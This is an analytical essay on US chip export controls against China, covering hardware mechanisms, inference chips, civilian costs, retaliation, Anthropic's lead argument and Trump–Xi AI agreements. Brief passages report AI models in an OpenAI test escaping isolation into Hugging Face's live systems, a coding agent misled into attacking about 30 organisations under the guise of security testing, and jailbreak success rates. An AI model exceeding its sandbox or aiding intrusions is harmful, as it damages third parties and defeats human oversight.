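Limits on connections between chips do even less to restrict deployment. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), hardware could cap the number of chips an owner can connect. This would make it harder to train a frontier model, but a rack of 72 modern chips can serve a trillion-parameter model to hundreds of users, and an army could run many separate racks. The cap may not restrict training for long either, because start-ups have trained models with up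 to 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents, connected over the ordinary internet.

To restrict what it is used for, a chip would have to report or check what it is running. Aarne and Petrie have studied a design in which a second processor, sealed in with the AI chip, supervises everything that goes in and out. The second processor could in principle refuse to run a model without an approved signature. But the PLA has asked for the same models that civilian hospitals and companies use, so a model's approval would reveal little about how it would be used. Approving each task would require someone to define a military task in terms that a chip can recognise.

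### Chips fit only for inference

Selling chips that can run models but are poor at training them looks like a compromise, because civilians could use existing AI while Chinese laboratories would find it harder to build the next frontier model. The H20 came closest to being such a chip.

The compromise separates training from deployment, but not civilian from military use. Police who use AI to read messages and army staff who use it to draft plans are both running models, so an inference chip suits them as well as it suits a hospital. For a government worried mainly about how a rival uses AI, inference chips may be the wrong ones to allow.

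The separation is also imperfect. *The H20 Problem*, a paper from the Washington think tank IFP, reports that DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 largely on Nvidia chips, the vast majority of them H800s and H20s. DeepSeek named only H800s for V3, so the H20's part in training may have been small. But developers now train reasoning models partly by having them generate huge numbers of answers and rewarding the good ones, and the H20 is best at generating answers. As these methods spread, a chip built for inference is becoming more useful for training.

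### Why checks weaken inside the rival state

Tools that depend on checking become less reliable once a chip is in a country whose government does not want the check to succeed. In Malaysia, the United States can send an inspector, ask the local police to investigate, and threaten to cut off a data centre's supply of chips. In China, an inspector needs permission from the government whose army may have the chips. The owner can disconnect the chips from the internet, and a state laboratory can spend months taking a few of them apart to find out how the locks work. If it succeeds, it can share the method with everyone else.

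rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* accepts this limit. It proposes easier exports for chips with location checks, meters or fixed connections, but excludes China and Russia because they could get around the security measures.

Beijing may also reject such chips. In July 2025 its cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over claims, which it attributed to unnamed American AI experts, that the H20 could report its location and be shut down remotely (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). If an unproven off-switch was enough to prompt a summons, a real one would probably drive Chinese buyers to Huawei. A secret off-switch might work once, but other countries would then have good reason to distrust every American chip.

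Ansari suggests aiming for chips that reveal tampering, since no chip can resist a determined state forever. Nuclear inspections work this way, using seals that show when they have been broken. But inspectors must be allowed to check the seals, and the other side must fear the consequences of breaking them.

| Tool | Could it limit the volume of deployment? | Could it limit the purpose? | Does it need the rival government's consent? |
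|---|---|---|---|
| End-user lists | Slightly | Yes, where the real buyer is known | Only for checks inside its territory |
| End-use promises | No | In theory | Yes, to verify them |
| Customer checks by cloud companies | Yes | Partly | No, if the data centre is abroad |
| Renting instead of selling | Yes | Partly | No, but it can forbid its firms to rent |
| Location checks | Yes, by reducing smuggling | No | No, if the chips are abroad |
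| Meters and off-switches | Yes | No | In practice, yes |
| Chips that check their workload | Yes | Perhaps, with much more research | Yes |
| Inference-only chips | No | No, they limit training | No, but it can refuse them |

The more ambitious tools could become possible if rival states consented to them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how these states might come to trust the same chip. They could review the design together, or each could supply one of two supervising processors that must agree before the chip acts. An international body would watch the factories and test perhaps one in a thousand finished devices. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, this sampling would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. With 100 devices, the chance falls to about 10%, though factory cameras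 and staff could also catch them.

Aarne and Petrie point out that breaking rules on deployment can take only a few compromised chips, while breaking rules on training takes many. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) deals with verifying AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips. An agreement covering work on that scale could include a national surveillance system or a large cyber operation, but it would miss a laboratory with 16 H100s.

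The agreement would also have to apply to both sides. Beijing has no obvious reason to let foreigners check what its army runs unless it can check what the Pentagon runs. That would mean allowing Chinese inspectors, or chips partly designed in China, into the data centres behind Project Maven.

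## Whether governments should try to slow a rival's civilian adoption

No available control on chips reliably blocks military use while allowing civilian use, so a government that limits a rival's chip supply also slows AI adoption in the rival's hospitals, schools and factories. Whether it should do so depends partly on what it hopes to achieve.

### Three aims

People who defend chip controls often combine three aims: keeping AI from a rival's armed forces and spies, staying ahead in frontier models, and holding back the rival's whole economy so that it has less money and industry to turn into power.

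Each aim requires different rules. A government would check buyers and users to keep AI from a rival's soldiers. It would restrict the large, closely connected clusters used for training if it wanted to stay ahead in models. Only a government that wanted to hold back the whole economy would have reason to restrict every chip that can run a model.

American officials have openly stated both a military aim and an aim to lead in models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave military and intelligence reasons in 2022, and Jake Sullivan spoke of a lead as large as possible. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent connected the two aims, saying that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Officials deny wanting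 to hold back China's economy. Bessent said the United States did not want to decouple from China and added, "We just need to de-risk." When BIS restricted remote access to chips in November 2026, it said it wanted the world to adopt American technology "for legitimate commercial purposes".

The rules go further than these statements suggest. Morrison Foerster explains that the November rule applies based on where a customer or its parent company is headquartered, so it covers a Chinese insurer as well as a Chinese arms maker. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, Paul Triolo, a partner in a consultancy, writes that officials who promised to protect a small set of technologies later named biotechnology and green technology as security concerns too. He also cites Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, who says export controls were not designed to maintain American technological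 dominance. If Wolf is right, even the aim of leading in models goes beyond the controls' original purpose.

The aim matters morally as well as legally. Philosophers of war distinguish harm that is foreseen but unwanted from harm used as a means. If Washington restricts chips to keep them from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), a Chinese hospital's loss of chips is an unwanted side effect, and Washington should welcome any way to spare the hospital. If it restricts them to weaken China's economy, the hospital's loss helps achieve that aim. The second position is much harder to defend in peacetime, which may be one reason no official has taken it.

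### Anthropic's case for a large lead

Anthropic's *2028* paper, published in May 2026, makes the fullest recent argument for tighter limits. It describes a competition on four fronts: which countries develop the most capable models, which use AI best at home, whose chips and models the rest of the world uses, and which stay politically stable as their economies change. Anthropic considers model capability the most important because it also drives domestic use and global adoption.

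Anthropic expects AI that transforms economies and armies to have arrived by 2028. It argues that democracies should build this AI first because the countries that do so will shape the rules for its use. It says Chinese laboratories have enough talent, energy and data to compete but too few chips, and that they have kept up by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and training their models on the outputs of American models. It argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12–24 months if they stop these practices.

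In the paper's good future, the United States and its allies lead China in AI in 2028, and the lead is growing. China does not match that year's best models until 2029 or 2030. Defenders use the time to repair their software, and Washington has more to offer Beijing in talks. In the bad future, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and the AI Plus plan has spread them through China's economy and army faster than American models have spread at home. Huawei and Alibaba also run cheap data centres across poorer countries, which gives Beijing influence there.

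Anthropic makes three proposals. The first is stricter rules and more money for enforcement against smuggling, offshore access and sales of chipmaking machines. The second is to deter Chinese companies from training on American models' outputs, perhaps through a law that makes the practice clearly illegal. The third is for the government to promote exports of American AI. None directly targets Chinese civilian users, and Anthropic says in the paper that it does not want to undermine the interests of the Chinese people. But the first proposal would reduce China's total computing power, and civilians would bear most of that loss.

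All three proposals would also help Anthropic's business, since it competes with Chinese developers whose models usually cost far less. Nvidia has the opposite interest, because it profits from selling chips to those developers. These interests don't make either company's argument wrong, but they are a reason to check both against evidence from people with less at stake.

Anthropic's case is most concrete about finding software flaws. Anyone could download a comparable Chinese model about five months after Anthropic gave selected partners Mythos Preview, so defenders had about that long to find and fix flaws. With a lead of 12–24 months, they would have had two to five times as long. The paper is much vaguer about how a lead would let democracies write the world's rules for AI, or why those rules would survive once China caught up in 2029 or 2030.

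In a reply published in ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding objects that Anthropic offers only two futures, one good and one authoritarian. He doubts that companies and countries will divide neatly into American and Chinese camps. The American start-up Perplexity, for example, lets subscribers use the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. In another possible future, the United States keeps a lead of a few months while both countries adopt AI slowly and unevenly, which is roughly what happened in 2026.

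Ding also rejects the idea that China would win on adoption if its models were nearly as good, because China has been slower to spread earlier technologies. If Ding is right, slowing Chinese adoption further would improve US security less than Anthropic supposes. It would probably also harm Chinese civilians less, because firms that are slow to adopt AI for other reasons would not have used all the chips that the controls withhold.

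### What ordinary people would lose

Nobody seems to have measured how much chip controls have harmed Chinese patients, students or workers. As a rough illustration, if AI adds one percentage point a year to China's growth and the controls delay this by six months, China's output would be about 0.5% lower than without them for as long as the delay lasted. In an economy of about $20 trillion, that is $100 billion a year, or roughly $70 a person.

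This average includes some serious losses. The AI Plus plan includes assisted diagnosis, and some people would die because a rural clinic got a useful tool six months late. People in other countries would lose too, since a drug that AI helped to discover in Shanghai could treat patients anywhere.

Defenders of the controls can reply that the shortage falls mostly on low-value uses, and that Beijing caused part of it by keeping H200 chips out of the mainland. Both points lower the estimate of harm to civilians, but some harm remains, because the uses counted as low-value include those of village clinics, which can't pay much.

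Another possible reply, that less AI would protect Chinese people from their own police, fails because reading everyone's messages would take only a few per cent of China's computing, and a state short of chips can supply its police first. Chinese citizens could lose some of AI's benefits and still face nearly all of its surveillance.

A government owes more to its own citizens than to foreigners, and $70 a person would be a small price for preventing a war or a crippling cyberattack. But that price is justified only if the restrictions actually improve security, which rules out those that slow AI adoption in clinics and barely affect the army.

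### How the controls look from Beijing

Chinese officials and commentators tend to see the controls as an attempt to hold China back. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said before the September summit that Washington wanted to talk about AI because it feared Beijing was gaining an advantage. They expected more restrictions whatever the talks produced. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) was less pessimistic, crediting the May summit with a more pragmatic approach to AI.

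American writing gives the suspicious reading some support. In the good future Anthropic describes, the United States uses its AI advantage to deter China and to win concessions on trade and security. Triolo says that Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have justified controls partly by arguing that a lead could force regime change. The *2028* paper does not say this, and it expresses hope for peaceful relations. Still, a Chinese planner who reads that a rival wants overwhelming superiority would be unwise to rely on that rival's good intentions.

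Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe and lead it to respond in kind. Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing had chosen self-reliance long before 2022. Anthropic notes that China launched its Made in China 2025 strategy and its national chip investment fund years before the controls. This is good evidence that the controls did not create the rivalry, but they may still have made Beijing more determined, because even the threat of losing supplies gives a government a reason to spend more on replacing them.

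Washington could make its stated aims more believable by sparing civilian users where it can. The November rule's exemption for recommender systems is one example, and licences for supervised renting abroad would be another. If BIS refuses nearly all of these licences, Beijing will reasonably conclude that Washington wants to hold back China's economy after all.

### Retaliation

China processes most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets for cars, wind turbines and missiles. On 4 April 2025 Beijing began requiring export licences for seven of them and for the magnets. Triolo blames American chip controls, which led Beijing to build a full licensing system of its own. But President Trump had announced sweeping tariffs two days earlier, so the chip controls were probably not the immediate cause.

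The next round is better evidence. BIS extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of companies already subject to them, and soon afterward, on 9 October 2025, Beijing greatly expanded its rare-earth export controls. Within weeks, both governments suspended their new measures. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), Beijing also promised to end its retaliation against American chip companies and effectively eliminate its current and proposed rare-earth controls.

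Ten months after that promise, the two countries were still working on American concerns about shortages, according to a White House fact sheet on the September summit cited in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The dispute remained unresolved in November.

Retaliation of this kind can undo some of what the chip controls are meant to achieve. Triolo says all American missile guidance systems contain rare-earth magnets and that replacing the Chinese supply will take years. Triolo also thinks Beijing will probably never license these materials for American military use. A control that makes the PLA's planning software slightly worse would do more harm than good if it also left the United States short of missiles. A country should not let a supplier veto its security policy, and the United States would need other sources of magnets in any conflict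 with China. But mines and magnet factories take years to build, so a government that expects retaliation should build them before it tightens its controls.

Beijing has also proposed restricting exports of AI itself. Its draft controls of 16 October 2026 cover 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft applies to deploying restricted models overseas but not to access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It also exempts technology that is already public. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

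The draft is mild as retaliation, because American companies can keep using the open-weight Chinese models they have already downloaded. It could matter more for future releases, since developers would need a licence, though a simplified one, to export open-source technology. If Beijing used the licences to block exports of its best models, American start-ups would lose a cheap supplier and the PLA would be unaffected. Hackers outside China would also lose access to new Chinese models, which Washington might welcome.

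### Lost sales and lost leverage

Export controls also hurt the companies whose sales they block. Triolo cites a 2024 study by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which found that the controls imposed significant costs on the American firms making the restricted technology. Those firms have less to spend on research. They also know less about their Chinese competitors, because BIS's rules made American engineers leave many Chinese chip factories.

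The losses have been smaller than some companies feared. Makers of chipmaking machines had warned of a "death spiral", but according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, the first two years of controls were very good for their business. Chinese factories probably helped by buying all the unrestricted machines they could. For AI chips, a worldwide shortage also reduces the loss, because Nvidia can often find other buyers for chips it cannot sell in China. This would change if demand outside China fell.

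One argument for selling chips to China is that it gives Washington leverage, because a country that depends on American chips has more to lose from angering the United States. Triolo favours a sliding scale, under which American companies could sell China better chips as the frontier advances, but never the newest. China would then continue to depend on American chips and remain behind the United States.

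Beijing seems to understand this and has in effect refused the H200. Bessent told CNBC that there had been a "paucity of orders", but the Chinese government was holding back companies that wanted to buy more. A sliding scale works only if there is a willing buyer at every step, and the Chinese state, the most important buyer, has decided that dependence is the greater risk.

### Does a close race make developers careless?

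Anthropic argues that a large American lead would also make AI safer. Suppose a developer needs three months to test a new model properly. If its closest rival is four months behind, testing uses up most of the lead, and the developer's managers will be tempted to skip some tests. If the rival is 18 months behind, the developer can finish testing and still be 15 months ahead. Governments in a close race may likewise avoid safety rules for fear of falling behind.

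Anthropic argues that Chinese developers take less care with safety, citing tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests models. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. Anthropic adds that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025.

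The gap in CAISI's results is too large to dismiss, even though the agency belongs to one side of the rivalry. It is evidence that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak, but it does not show that a close race weakened them. DeepSeek was months behind the American leaders and short of chips. A company in that position may spend less on safety because it is struggling to catch up, so a wider American lead could make its models less safe.

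American developers have been careless even while ahead of China. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in what it thought was an isolated test, had found a previously unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. *Sovereign by necessity?* blames the incident on human decisions, including inadequate isolation. OpenAI's closest competitors are American, so a bigger lead over China would have done little to reduce the pressure to move fast.

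ChinAI also disputes the theory behind Anthropic's claim. Ding quotes a paper on AI races by Armstrong and colleagues. In one version of their model, where each team knows only its own ability, adding teams makes the outcome more dangerous when ability is low but less dangerous when it is high. This result concerns the number of competitors, not the distance between them, so it does not refute Anthropic's claim, but it does suggest that simple intuitions about racing can mislead.

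Ding also argues, more practically, that tighter chip controls will make China less willing to cooperate on safety, especially if an agreement depends on chips that both countries trust. A government that has spent years replacing American chips has little reason to accept inspection devices inside them. Ding allows that controls might be worthwhile despite this drawback but wants their supporters to acknowledge it. Anthropic thinks talks will go best when the United States is far ahead, because China would then have more to gain from an agreement.

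The events of late 2026 do not settle whether new controls hinder cooperation. Trump and Xi agreed on principles for AI three days after BIS filed its rule on remote access on 16 November, so new controls clearly do not prevent all cooperation. But the principles were broad and committed both sides to very little, while Ding's concern is about agreements that would require inspections.

### Three years or ten

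Much of the disagreement is about timing, though how well the controls work also matters. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that controls could give the United States an advantage if AI becomes transformative within two or three years. If it takes a decade or more, China will have time to build its own chip industry, and the controls will have sped that up and cost American companies sales.

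| When AI becomes decisive | If the controls bind | If the controls leak |
|---|---|---|
| Within about three years | The rival runs much less AI at the crucial time, and its own chip industry catches up too late. | The rival runs nearly as much AI as it wants, and the controlling state still faces retaliation and lost sales. |
| After ten years or more | The rival loses some early growth, then runs AI on its own chips, which nobody else can cut off. | The rival loses very little and still builds its own chip industry. |

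A simple rule shows how likely the short timeline must be for controls to pay off:

**Chance of a short timeline × benefit if it is short > chance of a long timeline × cost if it is long**

If the benefit of controls under a short timeline is three times their cost under a long one, they are worthwhile when the chance of a short timeline is above 25%. If leaks halve the benefit, the chance must be above 40%. This rule ignores costs under a short timeline and any benefit under a long one, but it shows why people who agree about the costs can still reach opposite conclusions about controls.

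Forecasts of AI progress differ enough to change whether controls are worthwhile. The economists surveyed for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gave their rapid-progress scenario for 2030 a 14% chance. At that probability, the benefit of controls if rapid progress occurs would have to be more than six times their cost if it doesn't. At a probability of one in three, the benefit would need to be only twice the cost.

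Ding points out in ChinAI that Amodei's forecasts keep slipping. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, and by May 2026 Anthropic was writing about 2028. Ding jokes that such systems are always two years away. But a forecast that slips by a year or two can still be right about the decade. Over the same period, AI went from helping hackers to building complete exploits by itself, and the economists' 14% figure now looks low.

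The aims also have different timelines. Even a short delay in a rival's hacking tools can help defenders, but by the time adoption has large economic effects, China may be making enough chips for itself. Controls are therefore easiest to defend as a way to delay frontier models and large cyber operations, and hardest to defend as a way to hold back the economy, because the costs begin at once and the controls may no longer work by the time the benefit would arrive.

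The controls have partly worked. If they have reduced China's computing power by about 30% and delayed deployment by several months, they belong between the two columns. The American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* compares them to Western controls on technology for the Soviet bloc during the Cold War, which delayed their targets without stopping them. It recommends treating chip controls as a way to slow China's progress. A government can use a delay only if it has a plan for the time, such as repairing its software or finding other suppliers of magnets.

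### Adopting faster and defending better

A country can also improve its position without harming anyone else's civilians. If the United States can use five times as much computing power as China, it could raise that ratio to about seven to one either by cutting China's supply by 30% or by increasing its own by 43%. Increasing its own supply does nothing to provoke retaliation, and it benefits American patients and workers.

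Chips alone would not be enough to speed up American adoption, since many firms still use AI lightly. Under Ding's theory of diffusion, a government that wanted faster adoption would train more engineers and help small firms change how they work, which takes years. More fundamentally, raising American adoption relative to China's helps in an economic competition but does not stop a rival from using AI for a specific dangerous purpose. A Chinese unit with enough chips to search power-station software for flaws can still do so, however much AI American firms use.

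Cyber defence directly addresses the danger of AI-run attacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that over 18 months the best public models went from almost no progress on a realistic simulated attack to completing more than half of it. A full attempt cost about £65, so attackers can afford to target almost everyone. But *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that the AI-run attacks seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and outdated software. Organisations can fix these weaknesses now, and doing so protects them against attackers in every country, including those using models they have already downloaded, which chip controls cannot recall.

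Defence's weakness is that it must cover everything, including hospitals and town councils that often can't afford security staff and some industrial equipment that is too old to update. AI may help with this, as it did for Firefox's developers. Ding is not convinced that AI helps attackers more than defenders. Stronger defence would be a good investment under either timeline, which is rare among the options here, but it would not address weapons or surveillance.

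### Limiting access to models

A government can also restrict access to finished models, and has good reason to consider it. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used its coding agent to attack about 30 organisations by falsely presenting the work as security testing. The agent did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, and a few of the break-ins succeeded. The hackers were using an American model, so controls on chips in China would not have stopped them.

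The US government tried a sweeping version of this approach in 2026. On 12 June it barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including foreigners living in the United States. Kahn (2026) reported that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night because it had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones. According to Cyber Security News (2026), Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency had raised concerns that users could get around the models' safeguards. The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June.

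Lawyers at Just Security called the breadth of the order unprecedented. It largely harmed allies, whose companies and agencies lost the models without warning. *Sovereign by necessity?* concludes that other countries should protect themselves against a repeat, partly by keeping open-weight models on their own machines. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so an order meant to protect American security could end up increasing the use of Chinese AI in Europe.

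Narrower limits look more promising. Chatham House suggests combining thresholds on the computing power used for training with identity checks on cloud customers and limits on the type and number of queries each user can run on a model. An adversary would find it harder to get around all three than any one of them. These limits would do little harm to Chinese civilians, because their hospitals and factories largely use Chinese models.

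Anthropic's proposal to deter training on the outputs of American models would also limit access to those models. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill on the subject. Ding cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who argues that Anthropic's broad language could hurt American AI developers. A law would have to distinguish ordinary research from the use of thousands of fake accounts to harvest answers. Even a good law would not stop the PLA from using open-weight models that have already been published.

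### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Negotiation could restrict military AI without taking chips from civilians, if both governments keep their word. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. At the September summit they set up regular talks on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel and promised to speed up work on military crisis communications.

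The White House did not define what would count as an incident under the US-China agreement (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

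Even a loosely defined channel could be useful. If an AI agent from one country broke into the other's power grid, officials would have to judge within hours whether a government had ordered the attack. The July incident at OpenAI makes an accident a plausible explanation. A call would help only if the other side believed the caller, and that takes practice on smaller cases first.

Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that AI needed at least "minimum guardrails". Trump told NBC that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, and not to let AI act autonomously in major military actions. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither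 government has explained how this will work.

The agreement on human control targets military use directly, which chip controls can't do. But it has no means of verification, and it would allow most of what the PLA has asked suppliers for, including translation, target recognition and advice to commanders. It might also allow a human to approve an AI's plan in ten seconds. Further rules will be hard to agree on. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the Shenzhen gathering, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

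Chips could become part of a larger bargain. The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Before the September summit, the Heritage Foundation (2026) urged Trump not to give up technological leverage for short-term stability. In practice Washington has few good offers to make, because more H200s would win few concessions. High-bandwidth memory and advanced chipmaking machines would be worth much more to China, but selling them would help it build the chip industry that would make future American controls useless.
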